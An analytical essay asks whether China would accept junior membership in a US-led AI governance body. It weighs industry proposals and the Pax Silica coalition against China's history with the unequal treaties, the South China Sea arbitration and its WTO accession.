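# Would China Accept Junior Membership in a US-Led AI Body?

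## US-led AI bodies and what junior membership would mean

Since 2024 several AI executives have proposed that the United States lead an international body for artificial intelligence. The designs range from an alliance of democracies whose members would share chips and models to a forum that would write testing standards for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In most of them the United States and its allies would set up the body and write its rules, and other countries, including China, would either join later or deal with its effects as non-members.

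If China did join a US-led AI body, it would probably be as a junior member, meaning one with less say, heavier duties or less access than the leading members. It would also enter on set terms, which the existing members write and to which a newcomer can negotiate only minor changes.

China's answer matters more if the body is meant to keep the AI race from becoming dangerous than if it is meant to win the race, because only the first goal requires the opponent to take part. If the members agree to test their models longer before release and the strongest developer outside does not, every member bears the full burden of its restraint, gets only part of the safety, and has a continuing reason to quit. China is the most important outsider because Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) have gained quickly on closed American ones, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem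 Post. So a plan to start with allies and admit rivals later works only if the rivals eventually join.

A rival offered junior membership will compare it with its outside option, the best it can do by staying out. A large state's options include founding a parallel institution that does the same work under different leadership. China already has one, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi Jinping launched in July 2026.

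### What the proposals offer China

The oldest proposal would include China only at its final stage. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, scale up fast, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to a widening group of countries in return for their support. Amodei hoped that the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the contest with the democracies and accepting the same bargain as everyone else.

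That is a kind of membership offer, though the terms are steep. It works by making staying out worse for China over time, without improving the terms. It therefore depends on the coalition keeping a large enough lead for long enough that staying out hurts. If China stays close behind, it will never prefer to join.

OpenAI's first version was friendlier. On May 13, 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a US-led global AI governance body with China as a member. Lehane suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, according to *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. One way to start would be to connect the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) with the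 AI safety institutes other governments are setting up.

This is the clearest mention of China as a member in any of the proposals, but it has little substance. Lehane spoke of countries "including China, potentially" taking part. The IAEA comparison leaves the important terms open, because a body on that model could treat its members equally or very unequally depending on who inspects whom. Lehane also works for a company, which can suggest Chinese membership in Washington but has no power to invite China.

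At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, on June 17, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei proposed cooperation on areas including structured access to frontier models and a trade in chips and critical components "that excludes China". Quartz reported a milder version, in which he asked for coordinated limits on chip exports to China. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources describing a private meeting, so the exact scope of the idea is uncertain. Both versions would target China with a policy it had no part in making.

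Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with the "international democratic community", according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, but nobody made any commitments.

The Brookings commentary, which is not about China, advises the G7 to accept the executives' offer only if the resulting standards are enforceable. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignored that body's standards risked a financial blacklist. A state that stays out of a voluntary body loses little more than a seat, but if the standards are enforceable, it may have to follow them anyway in order to trade, despite having had no say in them. Enforcement would therefore push China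 toward joining but also give it more reason to resent the terms.

On July 1 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published his own plan in the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum of government representatives and independent technical experts that would set standards, analyze risks and act as a check on the AI companies and on the commercial pressure that leads to "unsafe racing". The forum would make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Taken literally, that condition is about conduct, so a one-party state could meet it.

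Two weeks later, in OpenAI's next statement, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) quoted Altman's sentence but set it inside a "democratic vision for AI", with a "US-led democratic AI stack" and a global approach built on democratic values. The statement does not mention China. The framing matters for China because Beijing could decide to follow a testing rule but could not meet a condition about its form of government without changing its political system.

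By September OpenAI had retreated to something more modest. Its September 21 proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, has a section headed "The United States should lead", but the United States would lead only the writing of technical standards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, these would cover how to measure progress toward AI that helps build its own successors, which automated research should trigger human review, and how to classify and report incidents. The standards would not be licenses or approval requirements, and each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. They were also not supposed to favor any country.

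The body would be the one Lehane had described in May, CAISI plus a network of national safety institutes. OpenAI named ten countries with such institutes, including Kenya, India and Singapore but not China. This version would place almost no burden on Beijing, which could adopt the standards or ignore them, but Beijing would also gain almost nothing because others would write them.

### What Washington has built

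Pax Silica, a coalition the US government formed and leads, has a different purpose from the bodies the executives describe. It deals with supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

The declaration's full text accompanies the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The signatories agree to work together along the whole supply chain, from mineral refining to "frontier foundation models", and to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They do not name China, but they object to "non-market practices", overcapacity and dumping, which are the usual Western complaints about Chinese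 industrial policy. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim more directly as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China.

The initiative has little institutional structure. Its text has no voting rule, no inspection clause and no procedure for admitting new members. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs it, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" at its second summit in June 2026 (Prokerala, *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership*, 2026). Entry seems to depend on whether the existing partners, above all the United States, trust a country.

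Many countries have passed that test. Argentina, Germany and the Netherlands signed in June, bringing the total above 20, according to the news agency IANS in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). The European Commission signed for the EU at the same time. Nearly three dozen governments also signed a separate declaration on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", whereas Altman's idea was a forum that would keep the labs in check.

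In August Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Jerusalem Post, on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of that AI declaration. The draft describes Pax Silica as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with it. It does not mention China, but a US official told Reuters that the point was "you can't have it both ways". Kazakhstan was then the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Reuters could not establish when the letter would be sent or whether officials would change it first, so it is evidence of how some people in the State Department think, not of settled policy. If it did become policy, China, as WAICO's founder, could hardly join Pax Silica without leaving WAICO, unless Washington waived the rule.

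The coalition tightened again on November 15, 2026, when ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a Pax Silica retreat in San Francisco. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the same ten. The State Department's summary, reported by ANI in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), refers to protecting the supply chains of a coming "Super Intelligence" era. The signatories identified two classes of asset to guard. Sensitive technologies include software, components and know-how that could give "hostile actors" military or intelligence advantages. Critical infrastructure includes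 ports, energy networks and communications.

The ten also plan five working groups, including one on security and resilience, and call for stronger enforcement of each country's own protective policies. The declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU had all joined Pax Silica by then but are not among the ten. It is unclear whether the ten think of themselves as a senior tier. Asked about the declaration the next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

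The Trump administration opposes global rules, and none of this amounts to support for them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Bloomberg reported the following May, in an article on Lehane's idea, that White House officials had indicated they would reject worldwide governance of the technology. The executives would therefore need to persuade the White House first, and then Beijing.

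Trump is more willing to talk to China than to build institutions with it. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Curi, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, 2026). Ruberry called the outreach "tentative" and mentioned a possible hotline (*OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, 2026). At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged governments to keep technology development open. Trump, opening a three-way meeting with Xi and Vladimir Putin, complained that past leaders had too often avoided talking to countries they disagreed with (Associated Press, *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Neither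 country would be a junior member in a hotline, which may be part of why the idea has got further than any plan for a shared body.

There is no public sign that the US government has asked China to join Pax Silica or any other US-led AI body, on junior or equal terms. The nearest thing is Lehane's remark in May. Beijing has therefore never had to answer the question directly, and any estimate of its answer must rely on how it responded to comparable offers in other fields.

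### Five parts of junior status

"Junior" is too imprecise a word for comparing such offers. Under OpenAI's September standards, China would have no role in drafting and no obligations. Amodei's entente would ask China to abandon a strategic contest. Both positions are inferior, but a government could easily accept one and refuse the other. Junior status is easier to compare when divided into five parts that can be checked against a treaty text or an institution's practice.

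| Part | What to measure | What the US-led proposals and Pax Silica contain |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and vetoes | Whether the newcomer has a vote, what it weighs, and whether others hold a veto that the newcomer lacks | US leadership throughout; no voting rule in Pax Silica |
| Who wrote the rules | How much of the rulebook predates the newcomer's arrival, and how much it can reopen | OpenAI's September list of ten safety institutes has no Chinese one |
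| Duties only the newcomer bears | Obligations in its entry terms that ordinary members do not have | Amodei's entente: adversaries give up competing. OpenAI's September standards: none |
| Exposure to inspection | Who may examine whose facilities and models, and whether this is mutual | OpenAI's plans run through CAISI, a US government office |
| Access to models and chips | What leading members receive that the newcomer does not | Altman's forum: access for those who follow the rules. Amodei at the G7: chip trade without China |

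The first two parts are easy to confuse. A country can gain a full vote and still live under rules it didn't help write, because changing a rule usually takes wider agreement than keeping it. If amendments require consensus, any founding member can block changes to the original text. The newcomer's vote then gives it power over future rules and very little over the existing ones that made it hesitate to join. But if a body makes all its decisions by consensus, every member has a veto, so a late entrant may have more power than its rank suggests.

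The third part, duties, counts only obligations that fall on the newcomer and not on ordinary members. A rule that applies to everyone can still hurt one country more. For instance, a freeze on training more capable models would bind American and Chinese companies equally while preserving whatever lead the Americans had when it began. Chinese negotiators would certainly notice, but their objection would be to the content of the rule, and it would stand even if China had been a founding member with a veto.

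Inspection may be harder for AI than in the older cases. Inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant, but companies train frontier models inside data centers with little outside visibility, as SiliconANGLE observed of Altman's plan. Checking compliance would probably mean examining computing logs, training methods and perhaps the models themselves, so the choice of inspector would matter a lot. OpenAI wants CAISI at the center of both American testing and international standard setting. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. If a US-led body used CAISI as its examiner, a Chinese company would have to show its most valuable work to an arm of a rival government, while an American company under the same rule would show its work to its own government.

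That June episode also shows how easily access can be lost. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security, and the company disabled both worldwide to comply. Customers in allied countries lost access along with everyone else. Anthropic restored Fable 5 around the start of July. If US allies can lose access this way, China would have even less reason to rely on a promise of it.

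Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise once it grows stronger. American officials would also have doubts about whether China would keep following the rules after it received advanced chips under a bargain.

The inferior terms in any of the five parts may be temporary or permanent. Temporary terms may lapse on a fixed date, which requires nobody's later consent, or when the newcomer meets some condition, in which case it matters who decides that the condition has been met. Pax Silica offers a small example of a lesser status that did not last. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* listed the EU, Canada, Taiwan and the OECD as having "guest status" in the coalition. This is close to associate status, which generally means a formal link that gives access to meetings and data but no vote. The EU became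 a full signatory on June 25, 2026, about half a year after the coalition's founding, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). But the EU is a friendly power whose entry the members wanted, so its quick promotion is weak evidence about how they would treat China.

A rising state would probably accept bad terms more readily if they expire, since it can wait and renegotiate from a stronger position. A ten-year transition is tolerable in a tariff schedule, but the leading AI models change every few months, so ten years of restricted access could cover the whole period in which the technology matters most. A government that believed this would treat a temporary disadvantage as a permanent one.

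## The unequal treaties and how Beijing invokes them

From 1842 foreign powers imposed what Chinese writers call the unequal treaties, which took away China's control of its tariffs, its jurisdiction over many foreigners and some of its territory. The treaties are central to the "century of humiliation", the period from the First Opium War to the Communist victory in 1949, and Chinese high schools teach every student about their consequences. An offer of junior membership in a US-led AI body would immediately invite comparison with the treaties, because China would again be accepting inferior terms. It is less clear whether the comparison would stop Chinese leaders from signing an agreement they otherwise wanted.

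### What the treaties did

The first was the Treaty of Nanjing, which British and Chinese negotiators signed aboard a British warship in August 1842. In the treaty, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*, China ceded Hong Kong in perpetuity and opened five ports, including Canton and Shanghai, to British merchants. It also agreed to pay 21 million dollars, including 12 million for Britain's war costs and 6 million for opium that Chinese officials had made British traders hand over. British troops would hold two islands until China had paid and opened the ports.

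The five ports remained Chinese territory, though Britons could live there under the supervision of British consuls. The treaty provided for a "fair and regular Tariff" but had no clause on foreign courts and none that extended British gains to other countries. Later treaties added both.

The United States, which had not fought, got its own treaty at Wangxia in 1844. Two of its articles, extracted in Columbia University's *Treaties of Nanjing and Wang-hea*, contain most of the system. Article II fixed the tariff and let China change it only with American consent. It also had a most-favored-nation clause, which automatically gave Americans any further privilege China later granted another country. Article XXI provided that an American accused of a crime in China would face only American officials applying American law, an arrangement known as extraterritoriality.

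Under the most-favored-nation clause, when one power won a new port or a lower duty, by war or by bargaining, every power with a similar clause gained it without giving anything in return. China therefore could not win one country's support by offering it special terms. It also could not easily withdraw a privilege, because as long as one country kept the old terms, the others could claim equal treatment.

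The tariff was a uniform 5 percent on foreign goods. Guo Songtao, China's first minister to Britain and France, observed in the 1870s that Western countries charged much more on imports, as much as 100 percent on some items. The historian Dong Wang recounts Guo's complaint in *The Dissemination of International Law and the Study of the Unequal Treaties*, along with a 1929 case that shows how foreign courts worked in practice. The foreign police in Shanghai raided gambling dens and arrested some three hundred people. The Chinese defendants got 50 days in jail or fines of $200 to $450. Most of the British only had to promise to stay away from such places, and the Spanish court let its nationals go with a caution because Spanish law apparently allowed the game. Two Russians, whose country had given up its extraterritorial rights in 1924, were jailed for 50 days and also fined $200.

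Historians have since given a more complicated account. Dong Wang cites Eileen Scully's work on Americans in the treaty ports, which describes extraterritoriality as a contest for advantage among Western governments, their unruly expatriates and Chinese elites. *China in the age of unequal treaties*, a chapter on more than five hundred such agreements, also questions the usual story of inevitable decline, but that is the story Chinese diplomats and the public they answer to learned.

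These treaties contained extreme forms of several parts of junior status. China could not reopen the tariff rules, it owed duties that the other side did not, and foreign officials exercised powers on its soil that Chinese officials did not have abroad. China also consented only under force or the threat of it, which is the largest difference between these treaties and any AI body now under discussion.

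Late Qing officials drew a lesson from this about international law as well as power. Western books on the subject had taught them that sovereign states were equal, but Western consuls did not treat China as an equal. One Qing diplomat wrote in 1891 that international law was "reasonable but unreliable", an early Chinese statement of the commitment problem.

### Recovering tariffs and courts

China regained both powers by treaty before the Communists came to office. In July 1928 the United States recognized China's "complete national tariff autonomy" in a two-article agreement, on condition that neither country discriminate against the other's trade. Under the Office of the Historian's *Treaty Regulating Tariff Relations* (1928), the agreement would take effect on January 1, 1929, or, if ratification ran late, four months after the two countries exchanged ratifications. They exchanged them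 on February 20, so the agreement took effect in June. Britain's equivalent had been in force since February 1, according to the UK Parliament's record of the *Treaty between His Majesty and the President of the Chinese Republic* (1928).

Another fourteen years passed before the United States and Britain agreed to give up their courts in China, in separate treaties signed on January 11, 1943, during the war against Japan. The American treaty, the U.S. government's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Republic of China* (1943), also surrendered rights in the international settlements at Shanghai and Amoy, and those that the powers had extracted in 1901 after the Boxer uprising. The accompanying notes ended the special privileges of American warships in Chinese waters. Ratifications of both this treaty and Britain's, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between His Majesty in respect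 of the United Kingdom and India* (1943), followed on May 20. In 1928 the English version prevailed if the two languages differed, but in 1943 both were equally authentic.

The Nationalist government, which the Communists drove from the mainland in 1949, won these concessions. Yet in 2001 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, listed among the Communist Party's achievements that "we have abrogated the unequal treaties imposed upon China by Western powers". The Party could fairly claim the return of Hong Kong in 1997, but the claim is wrong about tariffs and foreign courts, at least for the two powers that had started the system.

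### How the memory became policy

The new government's first statement on old treaties was fairly pragmatic. It appeared in the Common Program, a provisional constitution dated September 29, 1949, two days before the founding of the People's Republic (Modern History Sourcebook's *The Common Program of The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, 1949* (1949)). The Program required the government to examine the agreements the Nationalists had made with foreign states and to recognize, abrogate, revise or renegotiate each according to its content, rather than automatically reject those made by a weak government.

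China set out the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence in an April 1954 agreement with India on trade with Tibet. They are mutual respect for territorial integrity and sovereignty, mutual non-aggression, non-interference in each other's internal affairs, equality and mutual benefit, and peaceful coexistence. Dong Wang writes that nearly every Chinese textbook on international law features them prominently.

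When Beijing invokes the unequal treaties, it draws on the doctrine of sovereign equality, which holds that states have equal legal standing whatever their size or power. Wang Tieya, the most prominent Chinese international lawyer of the last century, accepted that states are unequal in fact but argued that they should still be equal in law, which he saw as a safeguard for weak countries against strong ones. But he thought unlimited sovereignty would lead to anarchy. Chinese lawyers have mostly been positivists, who hold that international law comes from what states do and agree to rather than from universal principles of justice.

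The doctrine therefore leaves more room for junior membership than Chinese speeches might suggest. If international law rests on consent, a state may agree to duties that others do not bear. China has a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council, which nearly every other country lacks, and has never treated this as a violation of sovereign equality. The doctrine does rule out duties imposed without China's agreement, and it gives Chinese negotiators a respectable argument against any clause that names China alone.

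For the first four decades of Communist rule, the Party said little about national humiliation. In *National Humiliation, History Education, and the Politics of Historical Memory*, Zheng Wang (2008) describes a "victor narrative" under Mao, in which class struggle explained China's past and the Party had led the people to triumph. In this narrative, foreign invasion was a secondary cause of China's troubles, after the corruption of its own rulers. Wang cites the scholar William Callahan, who searched the National Library's records and found no new Chinese book about "national humiliation" between 1947 and 1990.

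In June 1989, after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests, Deng Xiaoping told commanders that the leadership's biggest mistake of the past decade had been in education, because it had not told people enough about "what China was like in the old days". In March 1991 Jiang Zemin wrote to the education minister that even kindergarten children should learn modern Chinese history. Two directives followed in August, and in 1994 the Central Committee widened the effort into a national campaign for patriotic education. New textbooks focused on foreign aggression instead of class struggle and blamed the West for China's suffering. High schools made modern Chinese history compulsory, and from 1992 even science students were tested on it in the university entrance examination. Forty of the hundred sites that the government chose as national models for patriotic education commemorate conflicts with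 foreigners, including seven on the Opium Wars.

Xi Jinping has taken the campaign further. In a later essay, *The Past's Transformative Power* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2020), Zheng Wang writes that he had expected young people in a rich and powerful China to care less about old injuries, but that the years since 2012 surprised him. Xi's government created two memorial days about the war with Japan and moved the whole country to a single set of history textbooks. It also tied humiliation to the goal of national "rejuvenation", which gives the story a more confident tone than it had in the 1990s.

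Chinese officials and scholars have drawn different lessons from this history. In March 2011 Alison Kaufman, an analyst at the research organization CNA, described three schools of thought among them in testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, *The "Century of Humiliation" and China's National Narratives* (Kaufman 2011). The first regarded the international system as a Western instrument and wanted to limit China's part in it. Members of this school had called Washington's request that China become a "responsible stakeholder" colonialist, arguing that it would place a rich country's burdens on a developing one. The second thought that China had won enough respect to work within existing bodies and adapt them. The third hoped that China would lead the way to a different and less competitive order.

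All three groups started from the same history. The first would probably see a US-led AI body as a trap, while the second might join it and push for changes. The third would prefer an organization more like WAICO, whose language on sovereignty belongs to the same tradition. According to Kaufman, the return of Taiwan was the only demand that nearly everyone considered non-negotiable.

### The South China Sea arbitration

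China's clearest recent refusal of a foreign tribunal came after the Philippines started arbitration over the South China Sea on January 22, 2013. The Philippines brought the case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both countries had ratified and which allows one party to take certain disputes to arbitration without the other's further consent. China sent back the Philippine notice on February 19. The tribunal went ahead anyway, as the convention permits, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the case.

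Beijing set out its reasons in December 2014 in the *Position Paper of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (2014). It published the paper a week before the tribunal's deadline for a Chinese response (FPRI, *China Details Argument in South China Sea Dispute*, 2014) but did not submit it as a defense. The foreign ministry repeated that China would "neither accept nor participate in" the arbitration (*Ministry of Foreign Affairs of the People's Republic of China Is Authorized*, 2014).

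The paper made three legal objections:

- The real dispute was about who owned the islands and reefs, and the convention does not cover sovereignty over land.
- China and the Philippines had agreed, in bilateral statements and in a 2002 declaration with Southeast Asian states, to settle their disputes by negotiation.
- Even if the claims did concern the convention, they were part of drawing a maritime boundary. A state may exclude boundary disputes from compulsory settlement, and China had done so in a declaration of August 25, 2006.

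Beijing also argued more broadly that sovereignty leaves states free to choose how they settle their disputes, and that the Philippines had tried to take that choice away.

The Philippines had drafted its claims to avoid these objections. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, it stressed that it was not asking who owned any island or where any boundary lay. It asked, for instance, whether a given reef was the kind of feature that can generate rights over the surrounding sea, which does not depend on who owns the reef. The tribunal accepted this distinction in October 2015. Its *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* upheld jurisdiction over seven of the fifteen Philippine claims and left the rest for later. The tribunal also found that the 2002 declaration was a political document and did not bar the case.

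On July 12, 2016, the tribunal ruled largely for the Philippines. It found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources inside the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. China's foreign ministry declared the award "null and void" the same day (China Daily, 2016). China has not complied with the main findings, and the tribunal could not enforce them.

China freely accepted the convention's rules on disputes, which apply to every party, when it ratified in 1996. This makes the case different from the unequal treaties that began in 1842, even though foreign judges were ruling on waters that Chinese children learn are theirs. A government that rejected foreign jurisdiction in principle would probably not have ratified. Beijing accepted compulsory settlement when the cases were hypothetical, used a lawful opt-out ten years later, and refused outright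 when a neighbor brought a case that China was likely to lose.

Other great powers that had no century of humiliation have done much the same. In 1985 the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice, after the court had decided to hear the case, and it later rejected the judgment. Russia refused to take part when the Netherlands brought a case against it under the same sea convention in 2013. China's conduct needs no special historical explanation if powerful states generally behave this way when smaller ones take them to court.

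### A limit on leaders, or a language of refusal

The memory of the treaties may limit what Chinese leaders can sign. A deal that looked like a new unequal treaty would hurt them too much politically at home, even if it served China's interests. If so, changes to an AI body's form and to China's status in it could win China over. Another reading is that leaders decide on material grounds and bring up humiliation when they have already decided to refuse, in which case only better terms would change their minds.

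Scholars often discuss whether the Chinese sincerely see their country as a peaceful victim, and Kaufman believed that many do. But sincerity does not settle what a leader will sign, since one who believes the textbooks may still accept a humiliating agreement for its benefits, and a cynic may refuse a good one for fear of the reaction. The cynic's case fits a point that Zheng Wang borrows from the political scientists Judith Goldstein and Robert Keohane, that once an idea is part of a country's institutions, it can shape policy even when nobody believes it anymore.

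The best evidence for a real limit is popular anger that the government did not fully control. In May 1999, about 100,000 people converged on the US embassy in Beijing after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2008, Chinese students in Western countries, who had free access to foreign news, turned out to defend Beijing against pro-Tibet protesters. Zheng Wang argues that in such crises the government has to negotiate with its own nationalists as well as with foreigners, and must look tough to keep its legitimacy. These episodes show that the feeling exists outside the propaganda system, but not that it ever stopped a deal the leaders wanted. Zheng Wang also says he did not try to measure how much the education campaign contributed to nationalism.

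The timing of the official story supports the second reading. The Party set aside the humiliation narrative for four decades and revived it when it needed a new source of legitimacy. The South China Sea followed a similar course on a smaller scale. In 2011 Kaufman described the disputed islands as a less universal and more recent part of the narrative. By 2019, three years after the award, new history textbooks had substantially more material on territorial disputes and mentioned the South China Sea islands 31 times, according to a count reported in The Wilson Quarterly. In this case, the memory seems to have developed around an existing policy. Kaufman also pointed out that the narratives had been flexible enough for leaders to loosen their stance on non-intervention when China's interests changed.

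The second reading may not stay right. A generation taught in school that the reefs have always been Chinese may make it harder for a future leader to compromise over them, whatever the lessons' original purpose. AI has no comparable place in the textbooks, so a leader would probably have more freedom to join a US-led AI body than to compromise over territory. The exception would be a body that treated Taiwan as a state.

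China's refusal of the arbitration does not show which reading is right, because both predict it. The same is true of any bad deal that China has rejected in the language of sovereignty. Cases where material interest and status conflict are more useful. The memory of the treaties is a weak limit if Chinese leaders accept visibly unequal terms for a large gain and keep the resulting anger under control, and a strong one if they give up a large gain because of a clause that would harm only their prestige. Real concessions in return for changes of wording or ceremony would also be evidence that status matters to them, since a government that cared only about material terms would not make them.

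Internal records would help more than public conduct. If officials privately warned that a proposed agreement would look like an unequal treaty, and the leadership then changed its position, that would be good evidence that the comparison limits what Beijing will accept. Finding the comparison only in speeches made after the decision would be evidence against such a limit. Beijing releases few such records, so the best available substitute is a case from trade. In 1999, Chinese leaders faced a public backlash over concessions they had offered to join the World Trade Organization, and they had to decide whether membership was worth it.

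## Joining the World Trade Organization

China entered the World Trade Organization (WTO) on December 11, 2001, fifteen years after it first applied and on terms that no other member had accepted. Other governments had written the rules, and the United States had more influence than anyone else over China's entry. China's leaders signed even though critics at home accused them of selling out the country. Their decision is the strongest evidence that Beijing will accept unequal terms when the gains are large enough.

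### From the 1986 application to the 1999 deal

The WTO took over in 1995 from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. China was an original party to the GATT, but the Nationalist government gave up the seat in 1950 after its retreat to Taiwan. On July 10, 1986, Beijing asked to resume its membership. The GATT set up a working party on the request in March 1987, according to the WTO report that came out of it. Resuming a seat would have been more dignified than applying for one, and might have required fewer concessions. But Beijing lost the argument for resumption and entered under the article for new members. The preamble to its terms only recalls that China had been an original party to the GATT.

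For several years the working party mostly studied how a planned economy ran its foreign trade. The army's attack on the Tiananmen protesters in June 1989 interrupted this work. The bargaining became more serious after the Communist Party adopted the goal of a "socialist market economy" in 1992. China then offered lower tariffs and more open markets but insisted on joining as a developing country, with lighter obligations, as Lai (2001) recounts in *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA*. By 1995 the two sides had made little progress. In *China and the WTO*, the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith (1999), relying partly on anonymous interviews with Chinese observers, concludes that Li Peng, premier until 1998, made sure that China's offers fell short of the "commercially viable" deal American negotiators wanted.

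Opinion among China's top leaders shifted toward joining in 1998 and early 1999. Jiang Zemin declared in March 1998 that no country could escape economic globalization. Zhu Rongji, who replaced Li as premier, at first feared that foreign competition would overwhelm the state-owned companies he was trying to reform, but came to see it as a way to make them change. The Asian financial crisis had also slowed China's exports. President Clinton wrote to Jiang three times between November 1998 and February 1999 asking for a deal, and in late February an enlarged meeting of the Politburo apparently approved broad concessions.

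Zhu took China's offer to the United States, arriving on April 6, 1999. Before leaving, he said the negotiations had gone on for 13 years, long enough for his hair to turn white. Clinton's foreign policy advisers and his trade representative wanted to accept the offer. His domestic advisers warned that Congress would kill any agreement without more protection for American unions and industries competing with China, and Clinton sided with them. In the *Joint United States-China Statement* of April 8 (The American Presidency Project, 1999), the two governments welcomed "significant progress" but admitted that they had not reached agreement.

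The US trade representative's office then posted 17 pages of China's concessions on its website. Anyone in China could see how much Zhu had offered, and that Clinton had turned it down. Ministries that stood to lose protection had kept fairly quiet before the trip but now complained openly. Critics on the internet, and later student demonstrators, called Zhu a traitor. Others called the concessions the "new 21 demands selling out the country", after Japan's demands of 1915. After the Belgrade embassy bombing on May 8, critics in the military said the real traitor was Jiang, who had pushed for closer relations with Washington.

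At a Politburo meeting soon afterward, Li Peng reportedly attacked Zhu for acting too independently, misspeaking in America and reforming too fast. Fewsmith points out that none of these charges implied that joining the WTO was a mistake. Jiang told an internal meeting that China had waited 13 years and could wait another 13.

The talks stopped for about four months. When senior leaders discussed the effects of membership in early September, they expected strong foreign competition in farming, machinery, electronics and cars, and more inequality between regions, but concluded that the benefits were larger. According to Lai, they kept the decision within a small circle and ordered the media to avoid sensational coverage, which left the ministries and the nationalists with few ways to campaign against it. Jiang personally took charge of the WTO talks before the last round.

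The final talks, held in Beijing from November 10 to 15, nearly collapsed twice. Fewsmith thought the result was about as strong as the April offer. China limited foreign ownership in telecommunications to 49 or 50 percent, rather than the 51 percent on the American list. Washington accepted that China would join as a developing country and dropped a demand to extend US textile quotas from 2005 to 2010. But China's entry terms withheld several of the privileges that usually came with developing-country status, such as extra time to abolish export subsidies.

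China then reached an agreement with the European Union, and negotiations moved to Geneva, where the working party drafted the final terms. Fewsmith observed in *The Political and Social Implications of China's Accession to the WTO* that people in China, after years of anger that the West was keeping the country out, began to worry about what would happen once it got in. Ministers approved the terms at Doha on November 10, 2001.

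The "selling out" charge drew on what Chinese schools taught about the unequal treaties, and it was aimed at the Party's leader and the premier. It delayed the deal by some months and changed it only slightly. Fewsmith believed that if Clinton had said yes in April, Zhu would have gone home to applause, even if some of it was feigned. On that view, the concessions were tolerable but the public rebuff was not. The memory of humiliation seems to have limited how Chinese leaders could bargain in public more than what they could sign. This conclusion is somewhat tentative, because what outsiders know of the Politburo's arguments comes from anonymous interviews and from press reports that nobody could check.

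### Why Beijing paid

Lai traces the leaders' reasons partly to a cost-benefit report that the legal scholar Cao Jianming finished in late October 1999. Access to foreign markets was one of the main reasons. Textiles made up 23 percent of China's exports in 1998 and faced import quotas in many countries. By the end of 1998, 23 countries had brought 327 anti-dumping cases against Chinese goods, often under tougher standards than they could have used against a WTO member. China could only use diplomacy to resolve such disputes.

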